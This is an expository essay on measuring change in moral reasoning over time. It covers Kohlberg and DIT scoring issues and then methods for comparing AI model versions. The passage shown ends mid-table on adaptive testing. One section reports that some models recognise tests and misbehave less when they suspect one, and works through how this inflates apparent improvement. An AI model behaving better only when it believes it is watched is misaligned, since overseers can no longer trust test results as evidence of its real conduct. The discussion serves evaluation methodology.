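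Lind proposes that the students in the 1969 report had changed their attitudes but kept their ability to reason morally. He tested this by giving 844 German students a questionnaire in their first and fifth semesters. It measures how consistently people judge arguments by their moral quality, separately from which arguments they favour. The share of students with high consistency rose from 19.4% to 22.1%. Students who started with the highest consistency became somewhat more accepting of self-interested arguments and less accepting of principled ones.

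This pattern fits his explanation, but regression to the mean would also produce it. Students with unusually high consistency scores will mostly have rejected low-stage arguments and accepted high-stage ones unusually firmly. The numbers are also hard to reconcile, since Lind counts 312 students in the high-scoring group at the start, which is 37% of 844, not 19.4%.

Murphy and Gilligan's rescoring deserves the same scrutiny as Kohlberg's, because their new standard also turned falls into gains. A revision is more convincing if researchers can justify it without mentioning the result it removes, if scorers do not know which wave an interview comes from, and if the old scores are published beside the new ones. Kohlberg's revision probably corrected a real fault, but it does not show that all of the original 20% was error.

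### Choosing among reasons

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) does not need the scoring manual because respondents rate and rank prewritten statements, which is easier than explaining their own reasoning. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, compare the task to picking out a telephone number from ten years ago in a list of five, which most people find easier than recalling the number. Post-conventional reasoning rarely appears in interviews but often appears on the DIT, and Rest and colleagues attribute this to people understanding more than they can put into words.

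Crain reports that in early research by Rest, adolescents preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. A respondent can therefore get credit on the DIT for an argument they could not make or defend. The DIT and interviews may also place the same change at different ages, because a student could start to prefer principled statements years before producing one in an interview.

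Rest and colleagues, who developed the DIT, also make a weaker prediction than Kohlberg. They reject his staircase model and expect people to use several kinds of reasoning at once, with the higher kinds gradually becoming more common. A small increase in a person's low-stage reasoning from one year to the next would therefore not contradict their theory. This view is probably more realistic than Kohlberg's, but it is also harder to refute.

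### From the P-score to N2

For over 20 years the DIT's main score was the P-score, which does not measure how a person regards low-stage reasons. In *Alchemy and Beyond*, Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) describe their search for a replacement. One set of attempts applied sophisticated scaling methods to more than 58,000 completed tests, but every resulting score did much worse than the P-score.

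The score they finally adopted, N2, has two parts. One is nearly identical to the P-score. The other measures how clearly a person separates high-stage statements from low-stage ones:

discrimination = (mean rating of stages 5 and 6 − mean rating of stages 2 and 3) ÷ SD of these ratings.

The N2 score combines how a person ranks moral statements with discrimination, which is the gap between their average ratings of high-stage and low-stage statements, divided by the standard deviation. Researchers multiply discrimination by three so that both parts count about equally, add it to the ranking part, and rescale the total to have the same mean and spread as the P-score. Suppose a student ranks the same statements at the top in two waves, so the P-score stays the same. The student's average rating of high-stage statements also stays at 3.8, but the average for low-stage statements falls from 3.2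 to 2.6. If the standard deviation is 1.2, discrimination rises from 0.5 to 1.0. N2 rises while the P-score does not, because the student has become clearer about which reasons to reject.

In four studies of ethics teaching with 502 students in all, the matched *t* statistic, which is the average gain divided by its standard error, was 11.20 with the P-score and 13.94 with N2. Dividing by √502 gives average gains of 0.50 and 0.62 standard deviations of the change scores. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gain in these units, so a study using N2 would need about 35% fewer people to detect the same teaching effect.

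The saving is probably smaller in new studies. Rest and colleagues tried dozens of scores and kept the one that performed best on existing data, and the best of many candidates usually does well partly by luck. They also got the idea for the second part of N2 from one of the four studies, of dental students, so that study was not an independent test.

Using N2 to study development also poses a problem, because one of the six criteria for choosing it was that scores should rise in longitudinal studies. If researchers choose a score partly because it rises, its rise is weaker evidence that people develop. The other criteria reduce this problem because they include links with prosocial behaviour and support for civil liberties, which do not depend on scores rising. Rest and colleagues likewise argue, against Kohlberg, that a measure should do well on several kinds of evidence and not just produce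 an orderly sequence.

### Gains in college and beyond

Many longitudinal studies have used the DIT. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) summarise a dozen that compared 755 liberal arts students as freshmen and as seniors. The average gain was 0.80 standard deviations, which they call one of the most dramatic changes during college of any variable studied. A ten-year study found significant gains among both men and women, and among both people who went to college and those who did not.

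Gains can show up within two years. In *A Longitudinal Study of Moral and Ego Development in Young Adults* (1984), DIT scores rose significantly between 1977 and 1979, while a measure of personality development did not change. Not every course of study brings a clear gain, as the medical students in Zagreb showed.

The gain is large for a group but too small to detect reliably in a single student. A gain of 0.80 standard deviations is 12 points if the standard deviation is 15. With a test-retest correlation of 0.80, which is typical of the DIT, one person's score has to change by 18.6 points to count as reliable change. Even if every student really gained 12 points, only about a quarter would cross that threshold, and about one in ten would score lower as a senior than as a freshman. If the real gain were 6 points, which is plausible after two years, about one in four would score lower on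 the second test.

These figures are for the DIT, not Kohlberg's interview, but the argument applies to any test. A count of people who fell back means little without an estimate of how many would appear to do so through measurement error alone. Kohlberg and Kramer's finding that 20% fell back would be unremarkable on a test as noisy as the DIT, although a fall from stage 5 to stage 2 would still need explaining.

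The college studies also don't show what caused the gains. In samples that range from junior high school students to people with doctorates, education accounts for 30–50% of the variation in DIT scores. Lind argues that researchers have often mistaken the effect of education for the effect of age, because young people usually get older and more educated at the same time. He predicts that moral ability will stagnate or decline once education stops. The ten-year gains among people who did not attend college are evidence against a strong version of this prediction, although those people may have learned at work or elsewhere.

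### People who leave

Fifty-eight of Kohlberg's 72 boys returned often enough for the 1983 analysis, including the seven whose interviews were used for the manual. Losing only 14 people over twenty years is impressive, but the missing men may have developed differently. Excluding the seven, the share who regressed would have been 17 of 65, or 26%, if all 14 missing men had regressed, and 5% if none had. These extremes are unlikely, but they show how far dropout could change the result.

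A common mistake is to compare the average score of everyone at the first wave with the average of those who remain at the last. Suppose 100 students start with an average of 35. The 60 who stay average 38 at the start and 42 at the end, and the 40 who leave average 30.5 at the start. Comparing 35 with 42 gives a gain of 7 points, but the students who stay gain only 4. If those who leave do not change, the average gain for the whole group is 2.4.

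Researchers can reduce dropout by keeping several contact details for each person, paying participants and staying in touch between waves, all of which costs money every year. They can also estimate missing scores from earlier ones with statistical models. These models work if the recorded data explain who left, but they can't correct for dropout caused by something nobody measured, such as a student's loss of interest in moral questions.

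### Cohorts and practice

A study that follows a single age group can't separate the effects of getting older from the effects of living through particular years. The boys in Kohlberg's sample reached college age in the 1960s, when many American students were protesting against authority. The drop in their scores may have been due to entering adulthood or to living through that decade.

Starting with several age groups, as Kohlberg did, helps researchers check whether birth year affects scores. Boys who began at 13 were about 16 or 17 at their first follow-up, so researchers can compare them with the boys who were 16 at the start. If the groups score alike, being born three years apart probably made little difference. With each added age group, researchers must recruit and follow more people or put fewer in each group. Even with several groups, they can't fully separate the effects of age,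 birth year and calendar year, because any two of them determine the third.

The same comparison can mislead if people score differently because they have taken the test before. Someone who has argued about Heinz three times may have a better answer ready for the fourth interview. Researchers can check for this by adding people of the same age who have never taken the test. In *Prosocial Development in Adolescence*, Eisenberg, Miller and colleagues combined a panel they had followed for 11 years with adolescents interviewed for the first time. If, for example, panel members average 46 at age 16 and newcomers average 43, practice may explain the 3-point difference. Dropout may also explain it if the weaker reasoners have left the panel, so researchers should compare the newcomers with what the full panel would probably have scored.

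Practice effects on moral reasoning are probably small over long intervals. In one early experiment, over half of the sixth graders moved up a full stage after 12 weekly discussions of moral dilemmas, but Crain notes that later attempts usually produced a third of a stage or less. One interview every four years should have much less effect than 12 weekly discussions. Rest and colleagues report that on the DIT, comparison groups in studies of ethics teaching gained 0.09 standard deviations, against 0.41 for students who discussed dilemmas. Practice accounts for at most part of that 0.09, unless something else lowered scores.

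Researchers could avoid practice effects by using new dilemmas at each wave, but then they would have to show that the new dilemmas are equally difficult. The revised DIT has new stories and statements and no longer includes the Heinz dilemma. Researchers whose panel began with the old version should therefore either keep using it or give everyone both versions in one wave, which takes participants more time but lets the researchers convert scores between versions.

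### Do the questions still mean the same thing?

Keeping the wording fixed does not guarantee that people understand it in the same way. Measurement invariance means that a question relates to the underlying trait in the same way at each wave. A simple model of a person's rating of one statement is

rating = starting level + loading × trait + error,

where the loading is how strongly the rating depends on the trait. Suppose a student's commitment to moral principles stays at 3, with a loading of 1. At the first wave, the starting level for a statement about human rights is 0.5, so the expected rating is 3.5. A law course then makes the language of rights more familiar, the starting level rises to 1, and the expected rating becomes 4. The student seems to have developed but has only become used to the vocabulary.

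Researchers test for this by fitting the model to all the waves together, first letting the loadings and starting levels differ between waves and then forcing them to be equal. If the second version fits much worse, at least one statement has changed its meaning. They can let that statement's loading and starting level vary and use the other statements to keep the scale comparable. The test usually needs several hundred people, and it will miss a shift that affects all the statements equally. It also suits the DIT's ratings better than its rankings, because moving one statement up a ranking forces another down.

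Interview scorers can miss that the same answer means different things at different ages. Someone who says at 16 that Heinz should do whatever benefits him may not have thought beyond self-interest. At 20, the same person may say it out of cynicism, despite understanding the arguments of principle. Lind suspects that interviewers who didn't ask follow-up questions mistook some cynical students for stage 2 reasoners, making them seem to have regressed when they hadn't. More persistent questioning would help, but it makes interviews longer, and interviewers have to be equally persistent at every wave.

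The scoring manual can also change. In *An analysis of adolescent male and female responses to Kohlberg's moral interview*, Rupp (1996) scored interviews with 70 high school students using the 1979 manual, then rescored the same interviews several years later using the 1987 edition. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.73, but 48% of the students ended up at a different level. Researchers who changed manuals between waves could mistake such differences for development or regression.

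Some of the disagreement probably came from the scorer, not the manuals. Rupp did not also rescore the interviews with the 1979 edition, which would have shown how often the same person using the same manual gives an interview a different score the second time. The safest approach in a long study is to save every transcript and score them all at the end with one manual, in random order. The scorers should not know which wave each transcript came from. This can double the scoring work, since each interview may also need to be scored when it is new.

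### Gilligan's objection

Carol Gilligan made a more basic objection, that Kohlberg's scale treated abstract reasoning about justice as the highest form of moral thought and marked down people who focused on relationships and on how a decision affects others. His original sample included only boys. Early studies tended to place women at stage 3, where people reason from love, loyalty and concern for others, and men at stage 4, where they reason from law and social order. Gilligan thought the women were reasoning in a "different voice", concerned with care, that was no less mature.

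The objection makes two claims that need different evidence. The first, that the tests give women lower scores, is not true of the DIT. Rest and colleagues report that gender explains less than half a per cent of the variation in DIT scores, and that education explains about 250 times as much. In the study of young adults between 1977 and 1979, women scored higher than men, although differences in verbal ability accounted for the gap.

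Kohlberg and Lawrence Walker replied that the early gap in interview scores came from faults in the scoring, which later revisions had corrected. Rupp tested this reply. The new manual changed the scores of 14 of the 35 girls (40%) and 20 of the 35 boys (57%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the revision had mainly removed a bias against girls, their scores should probably have changed more often than the boys'. The one difference the study found in the kinds of reasons students gave was that boys appealed to blame more often.

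Gilligan's second claim is that the scale undervalues care, whoever expresses it. Equal averages for men and women do not refute this, because a scale could undervalue care in both equally. Rest and colleagues reply by limiting what the test is for. They distinguish macromorality, which concerns laws and institutions and calls for impartiality, from micromorality, which concerns personal relationships and calls for loyalty and care. They say Kohlberg's approach is mainly useful for macromorality.

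This answer is reasonable as long as nobody treats a DIT score as a measure of moral maturity in general. But N2 makes the second claim harder to dismiss. The DIT groups stages 2 and 3 as "personal interest", which includes concern for people one loves, and N2 subtracts the ratings of statements in that category. A respondent who rates Heinz's love for his wife as more important at the second wave than at the first will lose N2 points even if their view of justice has not changed. Their P-score would fall only if the statement about love displaced a principled one in the ranking.

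Studies that score several kinds of reasoning separately have found more varied patterns than a single sequence of stages would show. Eisenberg and colleagues, who studied reasoning about helping others, found that self-interested reasoning declined until adolescence and then rose somewhat, mainly among boys. Reasoning from other people's needs increased until mid-childhood or early adolescence and then declined. *Prosocial Development in Early Adulthood* reports that overall scores rose from age 17–18 to 21–22 and then levelled off or dipped slightly. One form of empathic reasoning increased only among women, a difference that a single total score would have hidden.

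Separate scores need more questions, however. *The moral justification scale* measures care and justice with only six short stories. Over about two weeks, its test-retest correlations were 0.61 for care and 0.69 for justice, both below the DIT's. A person's care score would therefore have to change by about 1.7 standard deviations, and their justice score by about 1.5, before a researcher could call the change reliable.

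## Comparing AI models across versions and updates

Developers replace AI models every few months and adjust them in between. A tester can give the old and new versions the same moral questions in the same week if the company keeps the old one available. But if the company changes a model or product without announcing it, the tester can no longer question the earlier system and has to rely on answers saved before the change.

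Comparing the two versions side by side is easier. The tester runs each dilemma many times on both and subtracts the old version's "yes" rate from the new version's. Suppose that across 40 dilemmas the new version accepts a sacrifice 6 percentage points more often on average, and the changes on individual dilemmas have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average is 20 ÷ √40 = 3.2 points, so the 95% range runs from about 0 to 12 points, which is weak evidence of a general shift.

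The average change can also be close to zero when a lot has changed. If the new version accepts more sacrifices on half the dilemmas and fewer on the other half, the changes cancel out. Testers can avoid this by averaging the sizes of the changes and ignoring their direction. Chance moves every score a little, so this figure will be above zero even if nothing has changed. Testers therefore also need to know how large chance alone would make it.

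### Twelve checkpoints from four model families

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated this for four families of models with public weights: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They tested three successive generations of each, for a total of 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights). Every checkpoint answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, in three prompt formats. This produced 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers.

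The benchmarks cover trustworthiness in general rather than moral reasoning specifically. One tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, two test for social bias, one tests whether models can identify toxic text, and one tests whether they can identify which requests to refuse. None of them presents a moral dilemma or scores the reasons models give.

To estimate how much scores would differ by chance, Fan and colleagues pooled the answers of all three generations of a family into one success rate for each benchmark and format, as if the three were the same model. They simulated new scores from these rates, averaged them across formats, and calculated the average size of the difference between neighbouring generations. Over 5,000 simulations, this difference averaged 2.22 points, and it exceeded 3.30 in only one simulation in a thousand.

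A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. If a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 3.5 points. Averaging the scores from three independent formats reduces this to 2.0, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.8. The average size of a normally distributed difference is about 0.8 times its standard error, or 2.3 points.

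The real differences averaged 8.00 points, 3.6 times the simulated figure. The simulation treats the three formats as independent, but a model that gets a question wrong in one format will often get it wrong in the others. Even if the extra formats added no information, chance would produce an average difference of only 3.9 points. The true chance figure should be lower still, because every generation answered the same questions.

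The published scores show that the families differed a good deal:

| Family | Average change between generations | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 points | 4 of 10 |
| Gemma | 8.3 points | 5 of 10 |
| Yi | 8.6 points | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen | 11.3 points | 7 of 10 |

Much of Mistral's movement could be chance. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5 to 51.3 and then fell to 24.7, which chance cannot explain. Two generations of Gemma scored about 30 on one bias test, and the newest scored 65. That test offers three options per question, so 30 is roughly what guessing would produce. The newest Gemma may have understood the task better rather than been less biased.

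Scores fell in 19 of the 40 changes, so a newer version does not necessarily do better on these tests. The audit can't isolate the cause, because developers changed the training data, the chat format and sometimes the size of the model together. Size was not the main cause, since scores still changed by an average of 7.68 points between generations of equal size. All 12 models are small by current standards, and four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect scores on moral dilemmas to carry over between releases any better than these did. Fan and colleagues recommend tying each score to one checkpoint and re-testing whenever the weights, chat format or training method changes.

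### Did ChatGPT become more utilitarian?

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compares how GPT-4o and o1-mini respond to moral dilemmas. OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, a few months after GPT-4o. The researchers asked each model 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley case and 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The prompts named the dilemmas without describing them, and asked for "Yes" or "No" and the number of people who would die.

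| Dilemma | Model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT gives decisively more utilitarian answers as its logical abilities grow. The differences they found are too large to be due to chance. But they tested only OpenAI's models, on two dilemmas with one wording each, and they acknowledge these limits.

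In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with the same version of GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, and found that the wording mattered a great deal. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time with the original trolley prompt, 100% of the time when the prompt described the case in full, and 99% of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". The two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, answered yes in 86–100% of cases whatever the wording. The gap between the models on the trolley case therefore almost disappeared with the reworded prompts.

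Asking what is permissible changes the question, because a person can think an act is permissible without thinking anyone should do it. The full description is better evidence because it kept the question "Should I pull the lever?"

Part of the original finding held for the footbridge case. When the prompt described the case in full, o3-mini said to push the man 71% of the time and o3 43%, while GPT-4o never did. Himmelreich also offers GPT-4o-mini as a counterexample, because it does not reason before answering but still said yes to the original trolley prompt every time. It is a poor counterexample, because Himmelreich concedes in a footnote that the model kept answering yes to the trolley case even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

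Using o1-mini may also have exaggerated the shift. In the self-driving-car dilemmas of *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, the full-sized o1 answered much as GPT-4o did, while o1-mini almost always saved the larger group. Pfeffer and colleagues may therefore have found something specific to one small model. To show a trend, researchers would need to test at least three successive versions of comparable models, with several wordings of each dilemma.

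Comparisons of model versions should also report how widely answers vary, since a new version can be more consistent without changing its average view. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 the same test 50 times each. Both versions rated arguments for and against what a group of workers did to their company. For the simplest argument in the workers' favour, the average rating changed little, from −0.20 to −0.34, but the standard deviation fell from 1.98 to 1.17.

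### Changes nobody announced

Himmelreich also found a silent change by accident. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later, the same dated version answered yes to the same prompt in 14% of 100 runs. This 16-point fall has a standard error of 3.8 points, so it is far larger than chance would produce.

Pfeffer and colleagues had used the same version and prompt earlier, so there are three measurements. The "yes" rate fell from 41.5% to 30.3% to 14%, while outright refusals rose from 1.7% to 13.7% to 21%. This fits Himmelreich's suggestion that OpenAI had changed its safety filters, which work outside the model's weights, though other changes to its servers could have had the same effect.

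*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing political bias across GPT versions that starts with dated version identifiers. Himmelreich's result shows that this step is necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI's API also returns a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration behind each answer. Himmelreich did not save this code but advises others to.

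*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with themselves three months apart, and suggested that several changes in performance had a common cause, a change in how well the models followed instructions. Such a change can also distort a moral test. If a scoring script checks for "Yes" or "No" as the first word, and an updated model starts with a sentence of explanation, the script may record the verdict as missing when only the format has changed.

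Chatbot users have even less information than API users. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days. The chatbots rated how 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms would affect the long-term flourishing of Americans. These ratings are judgments of consequences rather than moral verdicts, but the design would suit a moral test equally well.

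Two ratings of the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. Ratings from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of that increase to the order of the items, which changed every day but was the same for both runs on a given day. A better design would use the same few orders every day, so that researchers would not mistake the effect of order for a change over time.

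Vasilyev also found three changes in the services themselves:

| Chatbot | Change in the answers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, on six days | Comments 16% longer, reforms rated less contested | When asked, the model gave a later cutoff date for its knowledge |
| Mistral, from 27 September | Comments about three times as long or more, milder scores, less confidence | The company renamed an option and moved the account to a new interface |
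| Claude Opus 5, on five days | 8–14% of actions rated as having no effect, up from 0.2–2.5% | None |

Vasilyev used a permutation test to check whether the Sonnet days differed from the others by chance. The test goes through every way of picking six of the 29 usable days and counts how often the picked days differ from the rest by at least as much as the six Sonnet days did. For the reform scores, this happened in about 4 of every 10,000 selections. The method assumes little about the data, and it suits repeated moral tests because it treats all the answers from one day as a single observation.

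The Opus case needed more care, because Vasilyev had found the odd days by looking at the results. Some days will always look odd, so testing those days against the rest would have been circular. Vasilyev instead compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5, the next version, with all the days after it. Although that split put four ordinary days in the first group, 11 of 12 measures still differed.

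### How often to test

Audits of models' political answers and refusals offer some guidance on how often to test. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, an automated system that asks models to repeat encyclopedia text about 421 social issues and records when they refuse. Because the text is neutral and stays the same, a sudden rise in refusals is unlikely to come from the prompts. The system began with biweekly tests and now runs weekly, according to *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026).

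In September 2025, AI Watchman recorded a roughly week-long rise in GPT-5's refusals of text about abortion. A monthly test would miss a change that short about three times out of four. But frequent testing produces more false alarms, so testers should repeat the test before reporting a change.

*Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers shifted slightly, often when a company released a new version. A yearly test could not have matched these shifts to releases. The models also hedged more over time. On a moral test, a script that forces hedged answers into "yes" or "no" could make growing caution look like a change of principle, so testers should count unclear answers separately, as Pfeffer and colleagues did.

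The pattern of change in a model's answers can help identify the cause. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked 12 models for more than 100 days and distinguished sudden shifts from irregular variation. A sudden shift that lasts suggests an update, while irregular variation is more likely to come from random sampling or from a service that sends questions to different models.

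### Leaked questions and easy questions

A score can also change because of the test. Contamination usually shows up as a gain on published questions that does not appear on unpublished ones. To measure it, a tester splits the questions at random before publication and keeps one half hidden. Suppose two versions of a model get these scores:

| Questions | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
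| Published | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Hidden | 60 | 64 | +4 |

The 4 points measured on the hidden questions are the better estimate of real change, and the other 11 points probably come from contamination. Testing a commercial model sends the hidden questions to the company's servers, so the tester should check that the company does not train on them.

Testers can check whether a model is repeating what people usually say about a famous dilemma by writing an unfamiliar case with the same structure. If the model's answers favor the sacrifice in the trolley case but not in the unfamiliar one, its trolley answer may depend more on published commentary than on the facts of the case.

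Saturation is easy to spot because the differences between versions shrink. When Himmelreich described the trolley case in full, three of the four models answered yes every time, so that question can no longer measure whether a later model is more willing to pull the lever.

The usual remedy is a harder or newer test. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 security flaws that had become public more recently. It also gave the new test to the previous model, so the two versions could still be compared.

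The way testers choose harder questions can also bias the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built one set of safety tests around cases its existing models handled badly, because an earlier set had become relatively saturated. Choosing questions this way favours new versions through regression to the mean, the same effect that makes top-scoring students fall back on a retest. Suppose an old version answers each of 100 questions acceptably 80% of the time, and a tester keeps the 20 it happened to fail. An equally good new version will get about 16 of those 20 right and seem much better, but so would the old version if the tester ran it again. Re-running the old version removes this kind of luck, but the questions will still concentrate on its particular weaknesses, so it is fairer to choose hard questions without looking at any one model's failures.

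When testers have to replace questions, they can keep some the same in every wave, called anchor items. Suppose the old version scored 62 on last year's test and the new version scores 74 on this year's, a gain of 12 points. On the anchor items alone, the scores are 60 and 65, so the like-for-like gain is 5 points. The other 7 points probably come from the new questions being easier. If the old version is still available, testers can check this by having it answer the new questions.

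Anchor items should cover the same topics and range of difficulty as the rest of the test. Most of them should be hidden, because a leaked anchor item distorts every later comparison. If the model starts to improve more on the anchor items than on newly written questions of similar difficulty, the anchor items have probably leaked.

### A new judge model

Replacing the judge model can raise or lower every model's score at once. The essay *Version Drift* calls this evaluation drift, a term it also uses for corrected scoring scripts and new instructions for human reviewers. OpenAI warns in its system card that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards directly with new ones.

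The remedy is to have the new judge score the old answers as well, and ideally to have the old judge score the new ones. The results might look like this:

| Answers from | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70 | 74 |
| New version | 72 | 79 |

The published score rose from 70 last year to 79 this year, partly because the judge changed. When the same judge scores both versions, the gain is only 2 points with the old judge or 5 with the new one. The new judge may produce a larger gain because it gives higher scores to the new version's style, so people should grade a sample of the answers to help settle how much the model has improved. These checks are possible only if the tester has saved the complete answers, not just the scores.

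Errors in the test setup need the same treatment. OpenAI configured a health benchmark wrongly when testing GPT-6 Astra, and corrected the results 19 days after publishing them. It also updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions, so later models can be compared with Astra on the same tests.

### System prompts and retired versions

A new system prompt often causes a sudden change in the length and tone of answers as well as the verdicts. To find out whether the prompt or the model is responsible, a tester can ask the model the same questions through the API with a fixed prompt. If the chatbot's answers have changed and the API answers have not, the cause is probably in the product. Some companies publish their system prompts, so testers can check whether the prompt changed. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the five days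 when Vasilyev found odd results, and the cause remains unknown.

When a company retires a model version, researchers can no longer test it. OpenAI had withdrawn o1-mini by the time Himmelreich repeated the Hohenheim study, so Himmelreich could not check the most striking half of the original result. The repeat used o3-mini as the closest successor, but a different result from another model neither confirms nor refutes the original. Metaxa and Engler add that researchers can't find out how a model would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then. When a company announces a retirement date, testers should therefore run the full test on the old and new versions in the same week and save everything.

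It also helps to include the same model with public weights in every wave and run it on the same software each time. That model cannot change, so if its score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can recognise tests and may answer differently as a result. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo said GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because it so often recognised the tests.

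A new version of a model can seem to have improved morally just because it recognises tests more often. Suppose two versions both go along with a dishonest request 10% of the time when they recognise a test and 30% of the time when they do not. The old version recognises the test in 20% of runs, so its overall rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26%. The new version recognises it in 60% of runs, so its rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18%. The overall rate has fallen by 8 percentage points, but both versions would still comply 30% of the time in ordinary use, where neither suspects a test.

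The clearest sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark in its written reasoning, such as a guess about how someone will grade the answer. Testers can count these remarks for each version, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Testers can also present the same moral problem in two forms, as a bare dilemma and as part of an ordinary task, such as a request to edit a letter that misleads a customer. If the answers to the two forms differ more in the new version, test recognition is one likely reason, and the answers from the ordinary task are the better guide to how the model will behave in use.

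Newer models may also show less of their reasoning, which leaves less to score with a rubric. Testers should therefore ask every version to include an explanation in its answer, and score that explanation.

### Reporting a dated score

Even large companies leave out basic information. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that for one internal test of false statements, the GPT-6 Astra system card did not even give the number of questions. They also described how companies can raise their scores by re-running tests under different conditions. A report of a moral reasoning score should give:

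1. The exact model identifier, whether the tester used the API or an app, and the first and last dates of testing.
2. The rest of the configuration, with any system fingerprints and whether they changed during the test.
3. The number of dilemmas, wordings and runs, and how many of the dilemmas are anchor items, hidden or already published.
4. The judge model's exact version and its instructions. If either has changed since the last report, the new scores for the old answers.
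5. The shares of "yes", "no", unclear answers and refusals, without leaving any of them out of the total.
6. How much the score varied between days when nothing was known to have changed, and a 95% range for any change since the last version.
7. How often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and its results on dilemmas placed inside ordinary tasks.
8. Every set of conditions the tester tried, including those that gave worse scores, and any later corrections alongside the original figures.
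9. Where other researchers can get the complete answers, with the hidden questions removed.

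## Tests that adapt to the person or model

On a fixed test, many questions reveal almost nothing about a particular test-taker. For example, if a model says yes to the trolley case every time, asking it again adds no useful information. An adaptive test asks fewer such questions because software chooses each question based on earlier answers. Educational testers have used adaptive tests since at least the 1980s, and researchers have recently begun using them on AI models. They are useful for repeated measurement because they are shorter and their scores stay comparable when the questions change.

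### How an adaptive test works

The tester first needs a pool of questions with known properties. To calibrate the pool, they give the questions to a large group and analyse the answers with item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of an answer from a trait of the test-taker and properties of the question. In the two-parameter model,

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (t − b))),

where t is the test-taker's trait, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. P is the probability of an answer that counts towards the trait. Trait and difficulty share one scale, on which the calibration group usually has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When a test-taker's trait equals a question's difficulty, P is 50%. Discrimination is how steeply P rises around that point.

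A question is "difficult" in this sense if mainly people high on the trait give the answer that counts towards it, even if the question is not hard to solve. Suppose the trait is willingness to sacrifice one person to save several, and a yes counts towards it. The trolley case is then easy, because even people fairly low on the trait say yes, and the footbridge case is difficult.

The value of a question for estimating someone's trait is its information:

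information = a² × P × (1 − P).

For example, a test-taker with a trait of 0.5 might be given two questions, each with a discrimination of 1.5. If the first question has a difficulty of 0.5, P is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. If the second has a difficulty of 3, P is only 0.023 and the information is 2.25 × 0.023 × 0.977 = 0.05. The first question therefore gives about eleven times as much information as the second.

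The total information from a test is the sum of the information from each question, as long as the answers are independent once the trait is fixed. The standard error of the estimate is 1 ÷ √(total information). A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of 11.1, which takes 20 of the well-matched questions or 220 of the badly matched ones.

The test itself is a loop:

1. Start with an estimate of 0, the average, and ask a question with a difficulty near 0.
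2. Update the estimate. If traits follow a normal distribution and the first question has a discrimination of 1.5, a yes raises the estimate to about 0.5 and a no lowers it to about −0.5.
3. Calculate the information of every unused question at the new estimate, and ask the most informative one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit or the test reaches a maximum length.

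With a limit on the standard error, every test-taker gets a score of roughly the same precision, although some answer more questions than others.

### Putting two waves on one scale

Each calibration sets its own zero. If testers calibrate a new pool on this year's models, 0 means the average of this year's models, which may be well above last year's average. Anchor items show how to convert one scale into the other. Suppose three anchor items have these difficulties:

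| Anchor item | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

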